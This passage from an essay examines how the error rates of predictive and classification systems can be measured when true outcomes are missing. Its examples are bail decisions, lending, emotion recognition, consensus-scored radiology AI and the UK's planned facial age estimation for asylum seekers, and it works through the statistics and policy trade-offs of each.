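Here yᵢ is a child's actual result, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average in the training data. A team that predicted the average for every child would score 0, and perfect predictions would score 1. The best score for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only about 10% smaller than from guessing the average every time. Scores for the other five outcomes were also low. The best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark, and the size of the error depended much more on the family than on the technique.

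*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that the scores for different outcomes are hard to compare. One reason is that some outcomes were much rarer than others. Only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, so a program that predicted no evictions would have been correct for 94% of them.

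To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The first part, irreducible error, comes from differences between children whose recorded features are identical. The second, learning error, is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for children with those features. A boy the researchers call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. That term he was taking online classes in the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother put a stop to this. No algorithm could have found this in data collected when he was nine. Recording more facts about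 each child can reduce irreducible error, but it may increase learning error, because the model then has to estimate more relationships from the same number of children.

Lundberg and colleagues suspect that many life outcomes are similarly unpredictable, but say that a single task cannot establish this. Forecasts over a day, or of an outcome that closely follows its own past values, may be much more accurate. There is also some evidence that life outcomes can be predicted. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports success using essays by people born in Britain in 1958, whose education may not resemble that of pupils today.

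Even a weak prediction can be useful. If grades and predictions both followed bell curves, an R² of 0.19 would mean that about 40 of every 100 children predicted to be in the bottom fifth ended up there, compared with 20 of every 100 chosen at random. A school could reasonably use such a model to allocate a few free tutoring places, but not to exclude pupils, because about 60 of every 100 would be excluded by mistake.

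### Reading emotions from faces

Charles at least had a grade average that researchers could compare with the prediction. Emotion recognition software, which is supposed to tell from a face or voice whether someone is angry or bored, often can't be checked this way. Developers usually show people photographs and ask them to choose an emotion from a short list, or they ask actors to pose each emotion. The labels therefore record what an onlooker saw or what an actor was told to show, so a program that matches 90% of them may still not be good at telling what people feel.

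Psychologists disagree about how reliably faces show emotion. From the 1960s, Paul Ekman argued that a few basic emotions have the same facial expressions everywhere. His evidence included experiments in Papua New Guinea, where people with little outside contact matched photographs of faces to emotional stories. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that the link between emotion and expression varies too much for anyone to infer an emotion reliably from a face alone. People scowl more often when angry than chance would predict, but Barrett has said that they do so less than 30% of the time on average, and people also scowl when concentrating.

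On the other side, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network in 2021 to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression occurred in similar situations around the world. But the network learned from people's judgements of faces, and the researchers did not measure what the people in the videos felt.

Even if both sides are right about averages, an employer could still have no good reason to trust the software. Suppose a cashier is angry 5% of the time, and scowls 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise. She would then be angry only 24% of the times she scowls. The employer could ask her how she feels, but she may not want to say, and psychologists disagree about whether anger is a single kind of state that software could detect. Raji and colleagues list emotion recognition among the conceptually impossible tasks, quoting a criticism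 of its "oversimplified, questionable taxonomies". That goes a little too far, since scowling is weakly connected to anger, but the connection is far too weak to support a verdict on one cashier.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of her emails. It also exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons. Under the Act's preamble, tiredness is not an emotion, so a haulage company may use a camera that detects when a driver is falling asleep. Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk.

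A shop may therefore use software on its customers that it may not use on its cashiers, although the software is no more accurate on customers. The preamble cites as reasons the weak science and the imbalance of power at work and in education. Unlike a customer, who can go to another shop, a cashier may lose her job. The exception for safety is harder to defend, because wanting to prevent violence does not make a program that cannot recognise anger any better at it. An employer who relies on the exception should have to show that the program works for that purpose.

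### What would replace the classifier

The main reply to the critics is that somebody still has to decide. If a lender gives up its classifier, a loan officer will judge the applicants instead. She may be less accurate and less consistent, and nobody can check her refusals either. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is often noisy, costly and biased, and Lundberg and colleagues warn that people's predictions may be inaccurate too. A study of bail estimated that a model could greatly reduce the number of people detained with no increase in crime, though the researchers could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

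This reply shows that the burden of proof cannot fall on machines alone. If an organisation must justify its power over people, it must do so whether it uses a program or an employee to exercise that power. Banning unproven classifiers while leaving unproven officials in place could easily make decisions worse. There is still some reason to hold the classifier to a higher standard, since one faulty program can make the same mistake about thousands of people, and the organisation that buys it can test it much more easily than those people can.

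The reply is weaker when there are alternatives besides a human judge. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, in which a college would draw at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. They also favour simple categories, such as those American states used to ration Covid vaccines. People could understand why health workers and the elderly came first, argue about the order, and work out when their own turn would come. Another option is to help whole groups. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which aid based on individual predictions does better than aid to whole units only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. For example, a city with little money and very unequal schools might do better to fund the poorest schools than to predict which pupils will struggle.

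A fair comparison would test all of these options as entire procedures, with their staff, appeals and costs, on similar people, and measure what happened to those people afterwards. A city could do this for tutoring by randomly assigning some schools to use a classifier and others to use teachers' choices or a lottery. Where outcome data are missing, the comparison could still cover how consistent each procedure is, how often people manage to correct false information, and how much harm a mistake does. If nobody can show that either the classifier or the official is more accurate, accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

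Wang and colleagues discuss a proposal whose merit depends on the alternatives. In 2015, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used a model to predict which older Americans would die in the year after a hip or knee replacement, too soon to benefit much from it. They estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with healthier ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone operations for 38,533 people who would have survived. If there are enough surgeons, the hospital doesn't need to refuse anyone because of the forecast, and can tell patients the risk and let them choose. If there are too few, some patients must wait under any system, and the proposal might still be better than the existing queue.

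The case for refusing to automate a judgement is most convincing when nobody needs to make that judgement at all. A shop can operate without knowing whether its cashiers are angry. A university that sets a supervised exam does not have to guess who wrote an essay at home. Courts can send defendants reminders, which Wang and colleagues say reduce missed hearings, before they consider detaining those who might not turn up. Border officials, however, must house a young migrant with either children or adults, so campaigners who oppose facial age estimation at the British border also have to defend another way of deciding.

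## Can error be measured when the truth is missing?

Choosing between a program and an official to judge a migrant's age would be much easier if we knew how often each was wrong. Reliabilists need these error rates because they justify a verdict by the record of the process behind it. There are several ways to learn about error without seeing every true answer, though critics of automation often assume that nobody can obtain the rates and conclude that nobody should use the program. Some methods give a range, and others give a single figure that depends on an assumption. How well they work depends largely on why the truth is missing.

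### Bounds on a lender's refusals

Suppose again that a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, but this time 60 of those accepted default. The default rate for all 1,000 would be between 6%, if all 400 refused applicants would have repaid, and 46%, if none would have. The gap of 40 percentage points equals the share of applicants the lender refused, so it would be just as wide for a million applicants in the same proportions.

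These selective labels also distort what a classifier learns. Let Y = 1 mean that a person defaults, X what the lender has recorded about her, and D = 1 that the lender accepted her. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of default among accepted people with her record, but the lender wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance among everyone with her record. If loan officers accepted people with unstable jobs only when they interviewed well, unstable jobs will look safer in the data than they are. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the same problem in laboratory testing, hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

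D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem as a student advising a company that made very small loans. He could easily check a program where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the borrowers it would have refused had received loans. He could not check it where it would have accepted people the officers had refused. He adds that loans to people who default, the errors the lender can see, mostly hurt the lender, while the errors it cannot see mostly hurt applicants. A lender that judges its program only by its own records will therefore tend to correct the mistakes that cost it money.

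A lender can narrow the range by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and accepting the losses. Suppose it lends to 40 of the 400, and 12 default. Allowing for chance in such a small sample, the default rate among all 400 is probably between 18% and 45%, which puts the rate for the whole 1,000 between about 13% and 24%. The lender has also learned that probably more than half of the 400 would have repaid. It might still be right to refuse them, since one default can wipe out the profit on many good loans, but it could no longer truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would probably have defaulted.

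It would be easier to assume that some refusals were correct. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier methods that treat a case as a bad risk when several decision-makers consistently reject it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this idea in simulations modelled on a child maltreatment hotline, where outcomes appear only if staff decide to investigate. The method did best in every simulation except the one designed to make it fail. But it assumes that experts don't share a prejudice. If every loan officer distrusts people from one district, the method will count their refusals as correct, whether or not the applicants would have repaid.

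### Strict and lenient bail judges

A court cannot easily release defendants at random to see who commits crimes. But judges differ in how many people they release, and if they get their cases largely at random, their records can partly replace such an experiment.

Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The strict judge releases 700 defendants, of whom 95 fail to return to court. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 120 fail to return. Researchers can use an algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 800 by risk and pretend to detain the riskiest 100. If 50 of those 100 failed to return, the remaining 700 include 70 who failed to return. The algorithm would have released as many people as the strict judge with 25 fewer failures, and the researchers know whether each of those 700 people returned.

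In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study bail in New York City, with data on about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, using facts such as the charge and the criminal record but not race. In one simulation, which detained the people with the highest predicted risk, crime (here mainly failure to appear) fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of detentions, or detentions fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

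The study also found that strict judges did not simply detain the next riskiest people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that defendants with a 75% predicted risk went free almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that judges give too much weight to vivid but uninformative facts about a case.

The headline figures need stronger assumptions than the comparison of strict and lenient judges. That comparison can only add detentions, whereas the simulation also releases people whom judges detained. The researchers had to estimate what those people would have done if released, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that such estimates may be badly biased, because judges probably act on information that is not in the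 data. If a judge detains a man because he announces in court that he will leave the state, released men with the same record are a poor guide to what he would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains when they assumed that detained defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

Even the simpler comparison doesn't quite test the algorithm alone. In the example above, the lenient judge had already detained 200 people, perhaps for good reasons that weren't on file, before the algorithm ranked the rest. The comparison also requires judges to hear similar cases, and *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) cautions that outside factors may influence measures of a judge's leniency.

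Another criticism is that judges may care about more than whether a defendant returns to court. A judge who releases a mother so that she can look after her children may have judged her risk correctly. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. As *Man and machine* reports, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and that replacing their decisions where those mistakes occur would improve results. Whether replacing all decisions would help depends on how society weighs detention against misconduct. This result is more modest than the original but more secure, and it is still evidence against the claim that nobody can detect error when outcomes are missing.

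The most recent statistical work still needs assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only partial answers when judges may have seen something the algorithm did not. To get exact answers, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded facts.

### Comparing two procedures without knowing either error rate

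Researchers can sometimes find out which of two procedures makes more mistakes without knowing how many either makes. Suppose a court randomly assigns 2,000 similar defendants to two groups of 1,000. In one group the judge decides alone, and in the other the judge also sees a risk score. A decision is a mistake if it releases somebody without bail who then misbehaves, or demands cash bail from somebody who would have behaved without it. Let B be the unknown number in each group who would misbehave if released without bail.

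| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail demanded | 250 | 280 |
| Released without bail and misbehaved | 100 | 95 |
| Would have misbehaved, but faced cash bail | B − 100 | B − 95 |
| Cash bail demanded needlessly | 350 − B | 375 − B |
| All mistakes | 450 − B | 470 − B |

The judge makes 20 more mistakes with the score than without it, whatever B is, because B is the same in both groups and cancels out. The calculation works because the groups were formed at random, and it still works if one kind of mistake counts more than the other.

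*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool that Wang and colleagues criticised for training data that did not match some of the places using it. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation. Seeing it made the judge's decisions match the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes.

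The tool never decided a case on its own, so the researchers could only place bounds on how it would have done. In cases the judge decided alone, the tool was harsher than the judge 20.7% of the time, and the court could see how those released defendants behaved. The tool was more lenient 9.4% of the time, and no one could see how those defendants would have behaved under the more lenient decision. Each of these missing outcomes counts as a mistake by either the judge or the tool, so D'Amour's single-group version of the formula leaves a range of about 19 percentage points for the difference between their error rates. Using both groups narrowed this range enough to show that the tool alone would have done significantly worse than the judge at predicting failures to appear and new violent crime. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. A large language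 model also did worse than the judge.

These results come from interim data in one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The results do not contradict the New York study, since the Public Safety Assessment is a simple score based on age and criminal history, while the New York model learned from hundreds of thousands of cases.

The trial weakens an objection to reliabilism. A lender can sometimes support the claim that its program does better than its loan officers even when both error rates are unknown, but it needs to know some outcomes. If a border agency never learns anybody's date of birth, a randomised trial will show only that the program and the officials reach different verdicts.

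### Error rates from disagreement

Even when the true answers never become known, the verdicts contain some information about error. Three doctors who almost always agree are unlikely to be guessing. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate error rates from patterns of agreement, with an example in which several anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for an anaesthetic. Their method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each doctor's error rates as if those answers were correct. It then recalculates how probable each answer is for each patient, giving more weight to doctors who seem to make fewer errors. It repeats these two steps until the figures stop changing.

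Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a related method for medical tests in 1980. It needs only two tests, provided that doctors use both on two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each test's error rates must also be the same in both populations. The six unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and how common the disease is in each population. Each person gets one of four pairs of results, and the shares of the four pairs must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent figures, which gives six figures for the six unknowns.

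The idea is easiest to follow with three judges, who may be people or programs, answering a yes-or-no question. Suppose each judge errs equally often whether the true answer is yes or no, and that the judges' errors are independent. If judge 1 is right with probability a₁ and judge 2 with probability a₂, the earlier formula for agreement between a classifier and its experts gives

share of agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

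Now let c₁₂ be twice this share, minus 1. A little algebra gives c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), and the same holds for the other pairs. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ removes judges 2 and 3, which leaves

2a₁ − 1 = √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃)

Taking the positive root assumes that the judges do better than chance. If every pair agrees in 82% of cases, each c is 0.64, the square root is 0.8, and each judge is right 90% of the time, a figure calculated without knowing any true answers.

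### What imitation does to the method

Now suppose that judge 2 is a classifier that has learned to copy judge 1 exactly. All three judges are still 90% accurate, and judge 3 still decides independently. Judges 1 and 2 now agree every time, so c₁₂ is 1, while the other two values remain 0.64. The formula then gives judges 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100% and judge 3 only 82%. A partial copy causes a smaller error of the same kind:

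| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 (the classifier) | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Estimate if all three are independent | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Estimate if the classifier copies judge 1 in half of cases | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Estimate if the classifier always copies judge 1 | 100% | 100% | 82% |

Judge 3, the independent judge and the only one who could have exposed the shared mistakes, appears to be the worst. An agency that used these figures to decide whose opinion to drop would drop judge 3's.

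The agency could not detect the shared mistakes from three judges' data, because with three rates of agreement and three unknown accuracies, the formula fits perfectly. A fourth judge helps a little, because c₁₂c₃₄ would equal c₁₃c₂₄ if all four were independent. If judge 4 is also independent and 90% accurate, the first product is 0.64 and the second is about 0.41, so some of the judges must share mistakes. But the figures do not show which ones. They fit the truth, in which everyone is 90% accurate and the classifier copies judge 1, but they would fit equally well if judge 1 and the classifier were perfect and judges 3 and 4 were 82% accurate and shared mistakes with each other.

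Any classifier trained on past judgements is likely to repeat some of the mistakes in them. If it has learned a mistake that a whole profession makes, a method that estimates accuracy from agreement will count that mistake as accuracy when it compares the classifier with any member of that profession. Two tests can also err in the same direction when neither is based on the other. A boy who matures early may look older than he is on X-rays of both his hand and a tooth, so an agency that treats the two as independent will be too confident that he is an adult. A classifier trained on other evidence, such as biopsies, is more useful for this method because it is less likely to repeat radiologists' mistakes.

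*Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* (Asonov, Krylov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program developed at the Russian bank Sberbank to find mistakes in polygraph examiners' conclusions. The developers trained it on 2,094 recordings labelled with those conclusions. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024), in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, object that nobody knows which of the people examined were lying. In response to an earlier version of this criticism, the developers had said that they found and corrected 30 problematic conclusions. Kotsoglou and Biedermann reply that a reviewer can disagree with an examiner but cannot show that the examiner was wrong, so the labels were at best "adjusted". They doubt that such a system could satisfy courts that require information about a method's error rate.

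They are right that the bank cannot obtain an error rate by comparing opinions with other opinions of the same kind. But they go too far in calling a reviewer's disagreement "an act of will". If several reviewers examined a recording without seeing each other's conclusions and disagreed, at least one of them would have to be wrong. Agreement would be much harder to interpret, because examiners learn the same theory about how liars' bodies react. If that theory is false, they may all misjudge the same nervous but truthful employee.

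### Scores against answers that experts dispute

*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how testing a program against the majority answer of several experts can make a poor program look as good as an expert. Suppose that on each of 100 cases, 60% of experts support the majority answer. Another expert from the same group will match the majority about 60 times on average, and somebody tossing a coin will match it about 50 times. The expert has only about one chance in 60,000 of matching it 80 times or more, so the test can hardly show the expert's skill, even if it is great. If 90% of experts support the majority answer, the expert will probably score about 90, while the coin will still score about 50.

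The paper therefore recommends reporting results separately for cases with different levels of agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%. Elangovan and colleagues did this with 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, comparing AI models with three other radiologists. One task was to spot support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers. These are the accuracy figures for Google's Gemini 3:

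| How the five radiologists voted | X-rays | Gemini 3 | Other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 50 | 62% | 67% |
| Four to one | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 72% | 98% |

The model seemed almost as good as the other three radiologists on the X-rays where the five disagreed, but it was far behind them on those where the correct answer was clearest.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's overall F1 score was close to the radiologists' (0.66 against 0.68), but on the unanimous X-rays it was only half theirs (0.35 against 0.70). Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few different answers could have changed the result a great deal. The researchers also analysed about 200,000 mammograms. They had no extra doctor to compare with the program, so they simulated one by picking at random from the opinions used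 to determine the correct answers. The simulated doctor was bound to score 100% wherever those opinions agreed, which partly explains the program's large shortfall there.

The method measures how closely a program matches expert consensus, which can be wrong. Like the three-judge formula, it assumes that experts reach their opinions independently. If five lecturers all believe that a smooth style is typical of chatbots, they may unanimously accuse a student who writes that way, and a detector that agrees with them will get a high score. A good score on unanimous cases also doesn't show that the program helps with cases on which experts disagree, where a doctor would most like a second opinion.

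### Planted cases, delayed outcomes and consistency

An organisation can also mix cases with known answers in with the real ones. Airport security managers do this with software that adds pictures of guns to X-ray images of real bags, then count how many the screeners find. A university could add two kinds of essay to those its detector checks: essays from supervised exams and essays its staff had produced with a chatbot. It could then count the false alarms among the exam essays and the missed cases among the chatbot essays, without knowing who wrote the rest.

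Measuring a rare error rate takes many planted cases. If a detector flags none of n human-written essays, the university can be about 95% confident that the detector's false positive rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 300 essays. Showing that it is below the 0.0041% that Pangram claims would take about 73,000, which is feasible for a company but not for one department. The planted cases also have to resemble real ones. A student who asks a chatbot for an outline and then rewrites every sentence may be much harder to detect than a staff member who pastes in a chatbot's finished essay.

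Researchers can sometimes measure error by setting up an experiment in which they know the truth. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* reports a polygraph experiment in which the researchers knew who was in the guilty group and who was in the innocent group. The examiner classified 30 of 34 people correctly, or 88%, after excluding five of the original 39 examinations because of problems such as deliberate deep breathing. With those five included, accuracy would have been 77% if the examiner had got them all wrong and 90% if the examiner had got them all right. These results may not apply to an employee who could lose her job, but the experiment does provide an error rate, which Sberbank's labels could not.

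Delayed outcomes are often better evidence than planted cases, because they concern the people the program actually judged. A migrant's birth certificate may arrive two years after an official estimated her age, and a refused borrower may get a loan elsewhere and repay it. But the people whose facts emerge later are rarely typical. Suppose documents eventually arrive for 150 of 1,000 migrants and show that the program was wrong about 30 of them. The error rate is 20% among those 150, but it could be anywhere from 3% to 88% among all 1,000. Migrants from countries with working registry offices may be more likely to obtain documents, and the program may do better or worse on them.

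A verdict can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. If a lender charges a woman more interest because its program rates her as risky, the higher payments may cause her to default, and the program will seem to have been right. Outcomes also take time to appear, so when the lender learns how well the program worked, perhaps five years later, it may already be using a different one.

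Consistency tests need no true answers. The simplest is to give a program the same case again. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, researchers had language models classify each police report ten times, because such models can give different answers to identical text. A tester can also change something that shouldn't matter, as in the audit that compared the same CV in two file formats. Suppose an agency photographs 100 young people in two kinds of light, and its program calls 12 of them adults in one photograph and children in the other. One of the two verdicts on each of those 12 must be wrong, so, as with two officials who disagree, the average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement, here 6%.

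The test sets no upper limit on errors, since a program that called everyone an adult would pass it perfectly. The agency can make the test harder by using facts it does know. It may not know when a girl was born, but if it photographs her twice, two years apart, the program's estimates should differ by about two years. It can also check whether the program puts siblings in the birth order their family gives. A program with erratic estimates would fail these tests, but one that overestimates everyone's age by three years would pass both, and the agency would house a 16-year-old with adults.

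## Does accuracy carry over to cases nobody can label?

A border agency can count its program's mistakes about people who have birth certificates, then assume that the program is wrong just as often about people who have none. The British government relied on this assumption in July 2025, when it announced that it would pursue software that estimates asylum seekers' ages from their faces. The minister for border security told Parliament that the software, trained on people with verifiable ages, gives estimates with a "known degree of accuracy for an individual whose age is unknown or disputed" (UK Parliament, *Age assessment checks*, 2025). But its accuracy for those individuals is inferred from its accuracy for people whose ages can be verified. Reliabilists need the same kind of inference to defend a lender's refusals.

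### What has to stay the same

For the inference to hold, the labelled and unlabelled cases must be alike in several ways:

- The photographs must show the same mix of people, taken in the same conditions.
- A given appearance must mean the same thing. If two faces look alike to the program, they must be equally likely to belong to a 16-year-old, with or without papers.
- The ages in the test must be correct.
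- Officials must use the program on the same sort of case as in the test, and not only on the cases they find difficult.

A change in the mix of people is the easiest to correct. If the program's success rate within each group stays the same, its overall success rate on new people is

a′ = Σ w_g a_g

where a_g is the success rate for group g and w_g is that group's share of the new people. Take the imaginary border agency whose program was right about 98% of people from one region and 68% of people from another. Nine tenths of the people it tested came from the first region, so the program scored 95%. If seven tenths of the people without papers come from the second region, the agency should expect 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 68, or about 77%.

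When only the mix of cases changes, statisticians call it covariate shift. Reweighting cannot help with a group that nobody tested. It also gives the wrong answer if the same appearance goes with different ages among people without papers, and the agency could discover that only by learning their ages.

### The British plan

Immigration officers often have to decide whether to treat a young person as a child or an adult soon after she has crossed the Channel in a small boat. *Facial age estimation*, a Home Office guide dated 29 May 2026, describes the current rule. If a person without documents claims to be a child, officers may treat her as an adult only if two of them independently judge that her appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest she is "significantly over 18". If they doubt her claim but do not reach that judgement, they treat her as a child and refer her to a local authority,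 which often assesses her age more fully.

Mistakes in either direction can do serious harm. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation published with WIRED and The Independent, explains that a child mistaken for an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and may face detention and removal. An adult mistaken for a child may live or go to school with children.

The Home Office plans to give officers the software's estimate as extra evidence from 2027. An officer would always make the decision, and would not use the estimate if satisfied that someone is a child. The Home Office argues that officers work under pressure with little evidence, and that the software gives them a quick second opinion with known limits. It needs no medical procedure and costs a fraction of what X-rays or MRI scans would. The Home Office also points out that the software can allow a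 margin of error. For example, online shops often ask for proof of age from anyone the software estimates to be under 25, although the legal limit is 18.

Akhter Computers won the contract in May 2026, with the German company Cognitec supplying the algorithm as a sub-contractor. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* gives the contract's value as £322,000. In a July 2026 written answer (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister said that Cognitec had trained the algorithm on its own collection of millions of faces, not on Home Office photographs. The Home Office had not yet decided how to display the estimates or how much weight officers should give them.

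The minister also said that the Home Office had tested industry algorithms on about 2.5 million of its own photographs of people whose ages were known, and called the results promising. Detailed results are known only from a leaked internal report of April 2025, which the Home Office had refused to release under freedom of information law. According to Lighthouse Reports, the report covers seven algorithms and mainly discusses the best one. On average, that algorithm estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. Its average error was twice as large for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa as for other groups, and was 4.6 years for sub-Saharan girls under 18.

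The figure of 4.6 years rests on Lighthouse's reading of a document that the public cannot see. Lighthouse also could not establish whether the best algorithm was Cognitec's, so the Home Office may have bought software with a larger or smaller error for these girls.

### What an average error means for a 16-year-old

Assume that a program's errors are unbiased, so that it guesses too high as often as too low, and that they follow a bell curve. The average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, is called the mean absolute error, m. For a bell curve, the standard deviation σ is m√(π/2), or about 1.25m. The share of people aged exactly A whom the program estimates to be at least t years old is then

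1 − Φ((t − A)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The Home Office guide gives an error of around 2.5 years for the top systems near the boundary between 16 and 18. That implies a standard deviation of about 3.13 years, which puts 18 at 0.64 standard deviations above 16, so the program would classify about 26% of 16-year-olds as 18 or over. With an error of 4.6 years, it would classify about 36% of 16-year-olds and about 24% of 14-year-olds as adults.

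An agency can protect children by raising the challenge age, which is the estimated age at which the program counts somebody as an adult:

| Challenge age | 16-year-olds counted as adults, error of 2.5 years | 16-year-olds counted as adults, error of 4.6 years | 20-year-olds counted as children, error of 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 26% | 36% | 26% |
| 21 | 6% | 19% | 63% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 8% | 90% |

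These figures are idealised, but they help to explain what Lighthouse found in real data on Cognitec's algorithm. With a challenge age of 18, the algorithm was more than twice as likely to count a West African 16-year-old as an adult as an Eastern European one. With a challenge age of 24, it was more than ten times as likely. In the table, the ratio between the error rates for the two groups of 16-year-olds similarly grows from 1.4 to about 15. Raising the challenge age makes the inequality worse in relative terms, but fewer children in both groups are misjudged, so a West African child would still be much safer with the higher one. However, most 20-year-olds would then count as children.

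### What the American tests found

The data on Cognitec come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency that tests age estimation software. NIST (2026) uses four sets of photographs: visa photographs taken in Mexico, police mugshots, portraits taken at American immigration offices, and webcam pictures that officers took at the American border. The border pictures often show a face at an angle or in poor light.

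Lighthouse extracted the error rates from NIST's charts. Cognitec's algorithm classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults on the immigration office portraits, and more than two thirds on the border pictures. (*Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) attributes the second figure to the leaked Home Office report, but it comes from NIST's test.) Across all the datasets, the algorithm estimated that more than half of West African 16-year-olds were over 18, compared with less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe.

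Cognitec's algorithm must systematically overestimate teenagers' ages on border pictures. If it guessed too high as often as too low, half of its estimates for 16-year-olds would be below their real ages, so fewer than half, rather than two thirds, could be above 18, however large its errors were. If its estimates were spread as widely as in the example with an error of 2.5 years, it would have to add more than three years on average to the age of somebody who had just turned 16.

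In August 2025, Cognitec (2025) advertised that its algorithm had the best average rank across both sexes and six regions of birth in an earlier NIST test. It told Lighthouse that every algorithm NIST tests shows differences between groups, that image quality is often involved, and that its own differences are small for an algorithm of its accuracy. Even if all of this is true, the software may not be good enough for the border, because a high rank shows only that most competitors did worse.

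More recent results look better, but they come from another company's algorithm, which NIST tested on the Mexican visa photographs. According to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, Innovatrics had the best algorithm for people aged 13 to 17 in November 2026, with an average error of 1.45 years. In the idealised calculation, that would mean reading about 14% of 16-year-olds as adults.

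### From the test photographs to the border

The Home Office's tests resemble conditions at the border only slightly more than Mexican visa photographs do. Most of the Home Office's 2.5 million images came from applications for visas and residence permits. Only about 500 people in the tests had been photographed when officers first encountered them, which is usually when a dispute about age arises. Those photographs were "routinely worse" in quality than photographs of the same people months later.

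The leaked report also raises the possibility that trauma and hard journeys make people look older. It does not establish whether the software did badly on arrivals because of their health or because of the photographs. The Home Office could separate the two causes by photographing people twice on the day they arrive, once with the usual equipment and once in good light, and again in good light a few months later. A difference between the first two age estimates would come from the picture. If the third estimate were lower than the second, that would suggest the person had looked older than usual on arrival, since she would be a few months older in the third photograph.

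*The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers' Faces for Age Checks*, WIRED's account of the leak, adds that most of the tests used high-quality images of documented people, so accuracy may be worse in practice. The report apparently acknowledges this limit.

The documents may also be wrong. Where many births go unregistered, the birth date in a passport can be an estimate, so a person of "known age" may be a year or two older or younger than recorded. The regional categories are also rough. NIST's East African group covers people born in Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania but leaves out Eritrea, although many Eritreans cross the Channel.

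Even if all the photographs and documents were perfect, officers would use the software on people whose claimed age they doubt, often because those people look older than they claim to be, rather than on a typical set of teenagers. Suppose the software classifies 26 of 100 genuine 16-year-olds as adults, and officers doubt the 20 who look old for their age. If the software responds to the same features as the officers do, its 26 mistakes might include 14 of those 20. It would then be wrong about 70% of the children it was used on, even though its error rate in testing was 26% and every child came from the tested population.

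The numbers are invented, but the Home Office could measure the real effect. It would need to record which people with documents looked doubtful to officers who had not seen the documents, and report the software's errors for those people separately. An overall error rate for 16-year-olds does not show the effect, however large the sample.

### Whether officers do worse

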